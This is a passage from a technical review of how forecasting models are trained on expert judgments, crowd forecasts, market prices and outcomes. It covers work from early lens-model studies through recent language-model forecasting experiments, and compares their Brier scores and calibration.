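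Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best judge without using outcomes. A psychologist's consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Models of psychologists whose ratings resembled the group average did about as well as that average, while models of those who departed from it did either much better or much worse. Choosing the expert closest to the consensus is therefore safe, but it may exclude the best one.

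### Students, soldiers and advertising pages

Armstrong reviewed 11 published comparisons between experts and models of those experts. The models were more accurate in eight, tied in two and less accurate in one. He also cites a 1981 analysis in which Colin Camerer concluded that such models should improve judgments under "almost any realistic task conditions".

In 1971, Robyn Dawes fitted a model to the decisions of a committee that admitted doctoral students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The model's inputs included grades, test scores and the quality of the applicant's college. Across 384 applicants, its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the committee's decisions, and the committee had admitted nobody from the model's bottom 55%. After a year, Dawes compared the model's predictions and the committee's judgments with the progress of 19 admitted students. The model's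 correlation with success was roughly twice the committee's, but with only 19 students, chance alone gives a correlation a standard error of about 0.24.

Larger panels gave similar results. In one study, 98 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 110 others, and each did worse than their own model. Most of the models also beat the group's combined forecast. In the study of *Time* magazine's advertising pages, the thirteen forecasters made highly correlated forecasts. Models reduced the average error by 6.4%, and their largest errors were 80% as large as the forecasters'. A model fitted to the magazine's actual sales did even better.

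The models did worse than the experts in only one case, where they had learned a bad rule from the interviewers they were modeling. Interviewers for the Israeli military rated how likely each of 26,197 conscripts was to succeed, and researchers checked the ratings against later offenses such as desertion. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with the disciplinary record, and the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.216. Armstrong notes that the interviewers gave higher ratings to independent-minded conscripts, although there was little reason to expect independence to prevent disciplinary problems. The models applied this rule to every conscript.

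Fifteen psychiatrists made a similar mistake when they predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness correlated −0.03 with actual assaults. Previous assaults were a better guide. A model fitted to the psychiatrists' predictions would have learned to treat suspicious patients as dangerous, and correcting it would have required a record of assaults.

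Experts may contribute more by choosing the cues than by weighting them. Armstrong describes Dawes and Corrigan's reanalysis of four data sets, in which formulas that weighted every cue equally did better than models of the judges. In a study of insurance sales managers, an equal-weight formula also did better than a model of the managers. The researchers had selected the formula's cues using actual sales results, and the managers had probably been relying on the wrong ones.

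### When a model of the judge helps most

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled lens model results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the 2007 data, the judges had an average accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.64 for models of them. But the advantage varied a great deal between kinds of judges and tasks:

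| Tasks | Number | Judge's accuracy | Model's accuracy | *G* | *R*ₛ | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Novice judges | 200 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Expert judges | 27 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Researcher supplied the cues | 211 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Judge had to find or assess the cues | 40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

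Most of the evidence for the technique comes from novices who were given a few numbers in a laboratory. The linear model's advantage almost disappears for experts, because their judgments contain more of the valid information that the model discards. It also almost disappears when judges have to find or assess the evidence themselves, as forecasters do when they research a war or an election.

Experts faced less predictable tasks than novices. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for the differences, experts were more consistent than novices but no better at matching the true weights of the cues. Telling judges how the cues related to the outcome helped them improve, but feedback on outcomes did not. This may explain how an expert can see many harvests and still overrate long ears of corn.

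*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) argues that earlier reviews failed to correct properly for measurement error and other flaws in study design. Such flaws could distort the apparent differences between kinds of tasks, so the rows for experts and novices show the direction of the difference more reliably than its size.

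A linear model also fails when something important happens that its cues don't cover. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken leg cues". Armstrong's example is a racehorse with a broken leg. Anyone at the track can see it will lose, but a formula based on past races will still favor it. Armstrong reports that no researcher had found this to be a serious problem in practice, but forecasting questions are often about unusual events. A language model can read that the leg is broken, and it can learn complicated rules that a linear formula can't represent. It may therefore keep more of an expert's skill than the older models did, and also more of the expert's mistakes.

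### A recent test with the weather

Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the technique in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Improving out-of-population prediction*. They asked 1,440 Americans to predict each month's average high temperature in three cities, one in the United States, one elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere and one in the Southern Hemisphere. Half the participants worked alone. The others could first choose a large American city and see a curve of its temperatures. Nobody received feedback. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve answers for each city and compared both the answers and the curve with weather records.

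The curves reduced the average error by 0.75°F for people who worked alone and by 0.63°F for those who saw another city's temperatures. Both gains were statistically significant but small compared with the typical error of 16.1°F among people working alone. Averaging each month's answer with those for the neighboring months worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit came mostly from smoothing out erratic guesses.

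Giving people better information helped far more. Participants who saw another city's temperatures had an average error of 12.7°F, 3.4°F less than those who didn't. The researchers had chosen Southern Hemisphere cities partly because they suspected some participants would forget that the seasons are reversed there. Smoothing can't correct that mistake, because if someone predicts a hot July in Sydney, the curve fitted to their predictions will also show a hot July.

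Fitting curves helped most for cities in the Southern Hemisphere and had no clear effect for American cities, while seeing another city's temperatures helped most for American cities. The participants were not experts, and temperature follows a far more regular pattern than politics, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over to other forecasts.

### Outcomes that the experts' decisions hide

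Dawes could check the progress only of students whom the committee had admitted, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this difficulty in records where an expert's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. In bail decisions, for example, a court can learn whether a defendant will return for trial only by releasing them.

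The missing outcomes cause the most trouble when the expert knows something that the record omits. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, but half of them behave in court in a way that alarms the judge. If released, the alarming defendants have a 60% chance of failing to return, and the others have a 20% chance. The judge jails the alarming 500 and releases the rest, 100 of whom fail to return. A model trained on these outcomes learns that everyone with such a file has a 20% risk. If a court followed the model and released all 1,000, about 400 would fail to return, twice as many as the model predicted.

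Lakkaraju and colleagues address this problem with a method they call contraction, which uses differences between judges. It requires judges who receive similar cases but differ in how many people they release. Weighting the released defendants by the inverse of their chance of release doesn't solve the problem, because that chance depends on behavior that isn't in the file.

For example, suppose the most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 800 of another 1,000. The researcher uses the model to rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk and treats the riskiest 100 as if they had been jailed. That leaves 800 people, the same number that the stricter judge released, and the court knows whether each of them returned. If 80 of them failed to return, compared with 96 of the stricter judge's 800, the model's selection appears to be better. The difference may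 be partly due to the lenient judge, who had already jailed 100 people before the model was used.

Contraction can't test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. It also provides no outcomes for defendants whom every judge would jail. So a developer may have no outcome labels for the cases in which experts agree most strongly that they should act.

Forecasting has a version of the same problem because people act on forecasts. Suppose analysts give a famine an 80% chance, and governments send enough food to prevent it, so the outcome label is 0. A model trained on many such cases would learn that failed harvests and rising food prices are signs of safety, unless its data also recorded the aid. Expert labels made before the response would be better training targets, provided the analysts were forecasting what would happen without aid.

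### Trusting experts only where they are consistent

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning from experts' judgments where the experts are consistent with one another and from outcomes everywhere else. The proposal is meant for records in which the measured outcome captures only part of what the experts care about. In child welfare, for example, call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Later entry into foster care is a useful outcome label, but a child can suffer serious harm without ever entering foster care.

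Organizations usually assign each case to one expert, so there is no direct record of agreement. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate it indirectly. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, find the cases where its predictions are confident, and use influence functions to estimate how much each of those predictions depends on particular experts. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if some training cases counted for more or less, without retraining the model each time.

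Suppose the model gives two reports a 97% chance of an investigation. For the first report, reducing any single call worker's influence barely changes the prediction, because many workers have investigated similar reports. For the second, reducing one worker's influence lowers the prediction to 60%. The method would treat the first decision as consistent across workers and the second as one worker's habit.

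A developer then builds a merged set of labels, using the experts' decision where the estimated consistency is high and the recorded outcome elsewhere, and trains a single model on them. The choice of label therefore depends on the case, unlike in a reward that gives expert and outcome labels fixed weights on every question.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method in simulations of clinical decisions and on real child welfare records. Models trained on the merged labels predicted better than models trained on either the decisions or the outcomes alone. This suggests that expert labels can supply information that the available outcomes lack.

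The method depends on consistent experts being right. Goldberg's psychologists would be a difficult case, because their consistency was unrelated to their accuracy and most of their misweighting was shared. The corn judges overvalued long ears but agreed substantially, so they would probably have passed a consistency test too. Karelaia and Hogarth report a correlation of 0.42 between consistency and correct weighting across tasks, so consistency is a useful signal on average, but it leaves most of the variation in correct weighting unexplained. To use the method for forecasts, a developer would need outcome checks on the questions where the experts are most consistent, because the merged labels ignore outcomes on those questions.

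### What radiologists' grades missed

In medicine, patients can sometimes supply a label that doesn't depend on expert judgment. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale of visible damage. Black patients tend to report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, and one possible explanation was that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

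In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain directly from their X-rays. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If the average gap were 10 points on a pain scale, comparing patients with the same grade would reduce it to 9.1 points, and comparing patients with the same predicted pain would reduce it to 5.7. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

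The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grades left out. A model trained to copy the grades could have matched the experts perfectly and still explained only 9% of the gap. Adding radiologists would not have helped much if they all used the same scale. The researchers found the missing information only when they changed the training label.

Reported pain is also an imperfect label, because it depends on how people describe what they feel and doesn't directly measure damage to the joint. It was useful here because its errors were unlikely to match the radiologists'. Pierson and colleagues also found that how well the network explained the gap depended on the racial and economic diversity of the patients in its training data. Even with labels that are independent of the experts, a model can miss a pattern if those labels come from too narrow a group.

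## Language models trained on crowd forecasts and market prices

Unlike a linear model of the judge, which can use only the cues a researcher has recorded, a language model can read the same news as the forecasters it learns from. It can therefore imitate them on questions about wars, elections and court cases. Since 2022, researchers have trained language models on tournament forecasts and betting market prices, usually along with some outcomes.

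### Halfway between the crowd and the outcome

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a collection of 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments. Each question comes with a record of how the crowd's forecast changed while the question was open. Almost half the questions had not yet resolved, and some concerned events decades away. Zou and colleagues suggested training on the crowd forecast for the unresolved questions.

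Their experiment mixed the two kinds of label on resolved questions. One model was given ten news articles about a question and trained on the answer alone. Another was given one article for each day the question was open and trained to predict the average of that day's crowd forecast and the eventual outcome. When the crowd forecast was 60%, for example, the target was 80% if the event happened and 30% if it didn't. A model trained on this equal blend learns half of any error the crowd shares.

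Adding crowd forecasts to the training labels barely changed accuracy but greatly improved calibration. Averaged over three model sizes, mixed labels scored 37.8 and outcomes alone scored 37.2, while the crowd scored 82.5. The calibration error was 40% for the largest model trained on outcomes alone, 17% with mixed labels and 8% for the crowd. A likely reason is that an averaged target rarely reaches 0% or 100%, so a model that trains repeatedly on the same few thousand questions has less chance to become overconfident. The experiment can't confirm this, because the model trained on mixed labels also had a different design and received its news day by day.

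### Answers that beat the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, used the crowd as an anchor and the outcome as a filter. They had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 produce up to 16 answers to a question from different prompts and sets of news articles, each with written reasoning. They kept an answer only if its Brier score was better than the crowd's and its forecast was within 15 percentage points of the crowd's. The training target was then the average of the two forecasts. If the crowd said 60% and the event happened, the rule worked as follows:

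| Model's forecast | Kept? | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | No, worse than the crowd | none |
| 64% | Yes | 62% |
| 74% | Yes | 67% |
| 80% | No, too far from the crowd | none |

Because of the averaging, no target is more than 7.5 points from the crowd, so the rule is stricter than Lee and colleagues' summary suggests. Of 73,632 answers, 13,253 passed. Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 on only the 6,000 most recent of these because of cost.

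They added the 15-point limit because selecting answers that beat the crowd can make a model overconfident. The limit doesn't remove all of that risk. If the crowd forecasts 80% and the true probability is also 80%, the most extreme targets are 87.5% when the event happens and 72.5% when it doesn't. Weighted by how often each occurs, those targets average 84.5%, so luck alone could push the model's forecast as much as 4.5 points too high. The finished system was well calibrated and, if anything, slightly too cautious.

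Training improved the forecasts less than news articles did. On 914 test questions, GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.206 without news articles and 0.186 with them. Adding the trained model lowered the score to 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. A trained version of the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 0.183, slightly better than untrained GPT-4 with the same news, which suggests that the selected answers taught a useful way of reasoning.

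### Prices as the only label

In an Oxford thesis written in October 2025 and released the following June, Levy removed outcomes from the reward altogether. To measure how much noise in outcomes hinders training, Levy first ran a preliminary experiment on school arithmetic, training three versions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on word problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version received a reward for coming close to the correct answer. The second had a random target of either 100 or 0, with the correct answer setting the percentage chance of 100, so a problem with the answer 40 had a 40% chance of a target of 100. The third received a reward only for formatting its answer properly.

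The coin makes the signal much noisier. If the penalty is squared error, an answer of 50% is still only 0.01 worse on average than the correct answer of 40%, but the penalty for the correct answer is either 0.16 or 0.36, depending on the flip.

After 512 examples, the model trained on correct numbers got about 75% of answers right. The model trained on coin flips got 65%, and the one that learned only the format got 67.5%. Levy concludes that the noise usually did harm. But the coin-flip model's results had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, so it may have learned nothing rather than become worse. The experiment also compared noisy labels with perfect ones and included nothing like market prices, which have errors of their own.

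For the main experiment, Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume and gave the models a short summary of relevant news, written by another AI system. With a market price *m* and a forecast *p*, the reward was the negative cross-entropy,

*m* ln *p* + (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *p*),

with a floor of −5. Scores closer to zero are better. Levy trained each size of model twice, going through the questions once, and used the last 128 questions for validation.

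| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | not trained |

All three small models ended closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. Size made no clear difference after training, and the best and worst runs both came from the largest Qwen model. Levy suspects that the short summaries limited them all equally. When the summaries were longer, Claude improved much more than the small models did.

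The comparison is less impressive beside a forecaster who answers 50% to everything, which scores −0.69. Claude did barely better than that, and the untrained Qwen models did far worse. A forecast of 0% or 100% in the wrong direction can lose 5 points, so just five to eight such answers in 128 could account for Claude's entire deficit. Much of what the small models learned may therefore have been to avoid extreme answers. Xu and colleagues warn more generally that training can get credit for fixing a distortion that a simple recalibration would also have fixed.

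Many of the markets must also have been nearly decided. Even a model that matches every price exactly scores −0.61 on a market at 30% and −0.30 on a market at 9%, so an average of −0.31 is possible only if the markets were, on average, about as certain as one at 9% or 91%. The ceasefire market is an extreme case. Its deadline had passed three months before Levy collected the price of 0.6%, but the news summary wrongly stated that the ceasefire had been broken before the deadline, and the trained model answered 100%. This error had more to do with not checking a source than with poor forecasting.

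In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that four of the 512 short summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it. Levy calculates that these could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, assuming the gap is averaged over all 512 questions. If all four were among the 128 validation questions, the limit would be 0.156. Even that is smaller than the gap of 0.2 to 0.3, and Claude read the same summaries. Levy also regrets that the training and validation questions came from the same period, although in Levy's later experience this makes little difference.

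The thesis offers weaker evidence that prices are better labels than outcomes. Levy also trained models on resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. But those models had different questions and looked up their own information on Wikipedia, so the label was not the only difference. The training procedure also divided each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, a step that later research linked to overconfidence about chance events. Levy now believes this step weakened the outcome-trained results.

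The experiment shows that a small model can learn to come much closer to market prices from a few hundred labels, in two or three hours on a single high-end chip. Every score in the table measures agreement with traders, so the scores don't show how accurate the model is.

### How good a label is a market price?

Levy treats prices in busy markets as the best available estimate of the true probability, and recent results support that view for short horizons. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with the market price on 126 Polymarket questions that resolved around the start of September 2026. The market price had a Brier score of 0.134, better than any of the AI systems. When the market price put one side's chance above 80%, that side won 95% of the time.

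Some markets are more reliable than others. Xu and colleagues list thin trading, herding and traders' own mistakes as sources of error in price labels. In Halawi and colleagues' test set, the crowd's Brier score was 0.104 on Metaculus, 0.127 on Polymarket and 0.200 on Manifold, where people bet with play money. The platforms ask different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this gap. In a thin market, the price itself is unclear. If the best offer to buy is 2 cents and the best offer to sell is 10 cents, the midpoint implies a probability of 6%, but nobody has agreed to trade at 6 cents.

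Developers can exclude thin markets, as Halawi et al. and Levy did, or give them less weight. Either choice shifts the training data toward subjects that attract bettors. These tend to be prominent events with set dates, whose outcomes will soon be available anyway.

Prices can also be wrong in a predictable direction. *Long-shot bias* is the tendency of unlikely outcomes to be priced above their true probability, as horses with little chance of winning often are at racetracks. Bettors' enthusiasm is one cause, but the cost of tying up money can produce the same pattern even when traders know the true probability.

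Imagine an event with a true chance of 1% that will resolve in a year, and a "yes" price of 4 cents. A trader who wants to correct the price must buy "no" at 96 cents, for an expected payment of 99 cents. That is a return of about 3%. If a savings account pays 4% and the platform pays no interest on bets, the trader will leave the price alone. In general, if money elsewhere would grow by a factor *R* before resolution, nobody who cares only about the average return has a reason to correct any price between

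*q*/*R* and 1 − (1 − *q*)/*R*,

where *q* is the true chance. At 4% interest, the ranges are as follows:

| True chance | Resolves in 3 months | In 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0–2.0% | 1.0–4.8% | 0.8–18.6% | 0.7–33.1% |
| 30% | 29.7–30.7% | 28.8–32.7% | 24.7–42.5% | 20.3–52.7% |
| 99% | 98.0–99.0% | 95.2–99.0% | 81.4–99.2% | 66.9–99.3% |

For rare events, almost the whole range of prices that traders have no reason to correct lies above the true chance. A price of 4% on an event with a 1% chance overstates the risk fourfold, but it barely affects a Brier score because the error is only three points. Paying interest on bets would narrow the range, but trading fees widen it. With a fee of 2 cents a share, a trader has no reason to correct an error smaller than two points, even on a question that resolves tomorrow.

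A language model can tell from the question how unlikely an event is and how distant its deadline is, so it is likely to learn this bias from the prices. A developer could measure the bias in resolved markets and correct the labels, but very few markets have resolved at a horizon of ten years, where the range is widest.

### Training a calibrator on the crowd's disagreement

Averaging forecasts discards information about how much the forecasters disagreed. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, use that information to train a calibrator, a small language model with about a billion parameters that adjusts another model's forecasts. The calibrator reads the question and a first forecast from any other model, then produces a distribution of possible probabilities. The average of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its width indicates how uncertain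 that forecast is.

The spread is a blend of Beta distributions, which are curves over the range from 0% to 100%. Two of these curves can both average 60% but have typical spreads of 7 and 20 points. A single outcome can't train the calibrator to prefer one over the other, because both give a yes the same 60% probability. Dai and colleagues therefore train the average on outcomes with the logarithmic score and train the whole curve to match the distribution of human forecasts.

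On Metaculus, that distribution shows how many people gave each probability. Polymarket has only one price at a time, so the researchers used the range of prices over the market's life, which is a different quantity. If news moves a price from 20% to 80% in an hour, the calibrator receives a wide spread, even though traders may have agreed both before and after the news.

The researchers trained the calibrator on 7,824 resolved questions and tested it on 1,614 later ones. It improved the Brier score of every model in the table:

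| Source of the first forecast | Uncorrected | Calibrator trained on outcomes | Calibrator trained on outcomes and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.185 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

Most of the improvement came from outcomes. Adding the crowd lowered the score by another 0.001 to 0.003, which is no more than the typical variation between training runs, though the score fell each time. It also made the calibrator slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. A small gain is expected with thousands of outcomes, because the best blend of labels then gives the experts little weight. The crowd in this data was accurate, with a Brier score of 0.085 on the training questions, so the main results provide little evidence about what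 happens when the crowd is biased.

A version of the calibrator that was given no first forecast scored 0.140, better than Claude Sonnet 4's uncorrected forecasts. It had probably learned how often each kind of question resolves to yes, which a general-purpose model may not have learned. A model as small as the calibrator is unlikely to have reasoned better than Claude.

The calibrator also worked on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a market it had not been trained on. It improved the larger Qwen model's score from 0.238 to 0.228, while two standard recalibration methods made the score worse. Forecasts with wide spreads had larger errors. But a narrow spread reflects consensus among people, so if they all make the same mistake, the calibrator will tend to repeat it with high confidence.

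### Rewarding the reasoning instead of the answer

A trainer can also reward a model for the quality of its argument for a forecast, without using a target probability. Chai and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model this way in 2026. The model researches a question in stages. After each stage, it summarizes its evidence and current forecast, and the system clears everything else from its working memory. Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage without access to the outcome.

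The grader uses a rubric to score the model's searches, treatment of evidence, inferences, probabilities and the accuracy of its summary. Each of these areas has three criteria, marked 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is the share of available marks the model earns. If the model fabricates a fact or distorts the summary, the reward is −1 instead. A model that raises its forecast from 30% to 70% because of one unverified rumor would lose marks immediately, even if the event later happened.

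Chai and colleagues tested the results on 229 resolved questions from ForecastBench and on the 126 from Polymarket. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning procedures, and Levy used GRPO.

| Version of the model | Brier score, ForecastBench | Brier score, Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With summaries, untrained | not tested | 0.193 |
| Trained on examples of good summaries | 0.192 | 0.162 |
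| Then trained on rubric rewards (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Then trained on rubric rewards (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Rubric rewards without summaries (PPO) | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Rubric rewards without summaries (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.162 |

The best version scored better than much larger models, including GPT-5.5, on both sets. It also scored better than its own grader, GLM-5.2, on the Polymarket questions. The rubric's contribution is less clear. On the Polymarket questions, the summaries and examples account for most of the improvement, and the final step from 0.162 to 0.147 is about as large as chance could produce with 126 questions. The gain on ForecastBench is harder to attribute to chance. But the same rubric made the model worse on Polymarket when developers used PPO without summaries, so the method seems sensitive to how they apply it.

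Chai and colleagues base their case for grading the reasoning partly on a study of 150 attempts at 30 live questions. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. They infer that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. The result could equally mean that the errors they looked for don't affect accuracy much, and 30 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

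They also prove that grading each stage gives a less noisy training signal than waiting for the final result, with the same average direction. The proof assumes that each grade equals the expected final reward given the research so far, which is like assuming that expert labels are unbiased. A grader that systematically overrates detailed arguments or underrates predictions of sudden change would pass that bias on to the model.

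### Whether a model trained on prices can beat them

A model trained on many prices can average out their noise, but not an error that the traders share. If prices scatter by 5 points around the true probability with no bias, a model that learned the true probabilities would improve on the price's Brier score by 0.0025. Demonstrating an advantage that small at two standard errors could take as many as 1,600 independent outcomes. The model would also need all the relevant information that the traders have, whereas Levy's models had only a few paragraphs of news.

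No model in these experiments beat the crowd overall. Halawi and colleagues' system trailed the crowd, 0.179 to 0.149. Dai and colleagues' best calibrated forecasts scored 0.125, far behind the crowd's 0.061, although news that arrived late in a question's open period may have improved the crowd's score. Both groups used outcomes as well as crowd forecasts. Levy, who used prices alone, did not test the models against outcomes.

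A model that is less accurate than the crowd can still improve the crowd's forecasts. Halawi and colleagues averaged their system's forecasts with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight. A crowd forecast of 60% and a system forecast of 75% would combine to 63%. Averaging improved the crowd's Brier score slightly, from 0.149 to 0.146, so the system's disagreements with the crowd must have contained some useful information.

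It is hard to identify the questions on which a model should overrule the crowd. In Halawi and colleagues' validation data, the system did much better than the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, scoring 0.199 to the crowd's 0.246. On test questions in the same range, the scores were 0.238 and 0.240. Most of the advantage disappeared, as often happens when researchers choose a rule because it did well on the data they already had.

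Another approach is to give the model the price as evidence. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) does this for markets on whether particular words will come up in a company's earnings call. The prompt gives the market price as a starting estimate and instructs the model to revise it using the relevant documents. This produced much better calibrated forecasts than ordinary prompts, without any training. But including the price would make a reward based on price labels useless, because the model could earn a perfect score by repeating it.

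## Language models trained on outcomes alone

Crowd forecasts and market prices are attractive as labels because outcomes are scarce, but several research groups argue that outcomes can be made plentiful. A trainer can ask a language model to forecast events that happened after its knowledge cutoff, then look up the answers. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the passage of time as a free source of labels. If software can turn a year of news into tens of thousands of questions, a trainer can reward a model on outcomes alone, without consulting experts.

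### Writing questions after the event

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated training questions from about 248,000 news articles dated June 2023 to April 2025. One language model wrote three questions for each article, each with background, resolution rules and a short answer taken from the text. A typical question asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, most often because the article didn't clearly support the answer. It then picked the best remaining question from each article and rewrote any wording that gave the answer away. The resulting training set, OpenForesight, contains 52,183 questions, 7% of those first written.

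Without the rewriting, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because the model learned to look for giveaways. With the rewriting but none of the other filters, the model needed three times as much data and compute to reach the same accuracy.

OpenForesight uses questions whose answers are names and places because a model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time with bad reasoning. The model gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. For an answer with a true chance *c* of being right, the best expected score is *c*². Chandak and colleagues found that this score alone discouraged exploration on hard questions. A likely reason is that replacing an answer that has a 5% chance of being right with one that has a 10% chance raises the best expected score by only 0.0075. An extra point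 for each correct answer adds another 0.05 to that gain, so they combined the score with a reward for correct answers. Rewarding correct answers alone damaged calibration.

Software can also write questions before the event and resolve them later. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and looked up the answers in January. An expert who checked 100 of the results found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have cancelled. Each check took 13 minutes on average. At that pace, checking all of OpenForesight would take about 11,300 hours, so anyone who trains on generated questions has to accept some wrong labels.

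### What outcomes alone have taught

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, and its reward was its negative Brier score. The researchers then tested it on 1,265 later market questions.

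| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a leading model at the time and probably a far larger one, but it did not beat the market. It is less clear how much the generated questions helped, because a version trained on the 10,000 market questions alone scored 0.199, and the improvement to 0.190 also includes the benefit of combining seven forecasts.

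In a simulation, the researchers bought one share per question, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, and added a cent for costs. The model's bets earned $52, a return of more than 10%, compared with $39 for o1's. This suggests that the model's forecasts, like those of Halawi and colleagues' system, contained some information that the crowd's lacked.

Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025. They made their design choices on a small validation set and did not look at test results until the end, so they could not tune those choices to the test.

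*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Mantic's March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, reports another success. Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" On a Metaculus test set, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models of the time. The score is logarithmic, with 0 for answering 50% every time and 100 for perfect foresight. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the true outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. Always answering 18.8%, the share of comparable questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

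The Mantic model also made different mistakes from the others. The best combination of five forecasts included two from it and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Adding a model trained on outcomes to a panel of similar models can therefore make the panel's errors more independent.

### Letting the model do its own research

Mantic's model gained 7 points from training when it started with a prepared research summary and forecasting tools, but only 3 without them. In October 2026, two studies had models do their own research and rewarded them for the resulting forecasts.

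In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a Qwen model search the web, read pages and retrieve financial data before forecasting 2,113 Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, for about 5% of the cost. That gap is too small to mean much, and every model in the comparison did worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The researchers had made the questions hard by leaving out any with a market price below 10% or above 90%. The gains in behavior were clearer, as the trained model submitted a forecast almost every time, up from 79%, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

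The market price scored 0.189 on the same questions. When Afifi and colleagues showed the models this price, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215. Without it, each model's score was worse by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the largest training effect the researchers measured. On these questions, seeing the crowd's judgment improved a model's forecasts far more than training on 2,113 outcomes did.

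In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model research the same event on several dates before resolution and scored every forecast against the eventual answer. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Many of the questions had several possible answers, in which case the Brier score sums the squared errors for all of them and can be as high as 2. Giving every answer equal probability scored 0.771, the untrained model 0.731, a model trained on one date per event 0.668, and a model trained on several dates 0.626. Forecasts made more than 14 days before resolution improved most.

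Forecasting the same event from several dates shows the model how the event looks with more and less evidence, but it doesn't add outcomes, because four forecasts of one election all depend on the same result. To find out what the trained model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave the articles it had collected to other models. Those articles improved forecasts by 0.011 to 0.016 compared with articles the untrained model had found. When the trained and untrained models used identical articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities rather than from better searching. Even so, the trained model typically gave the true outcome only about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd gave it.

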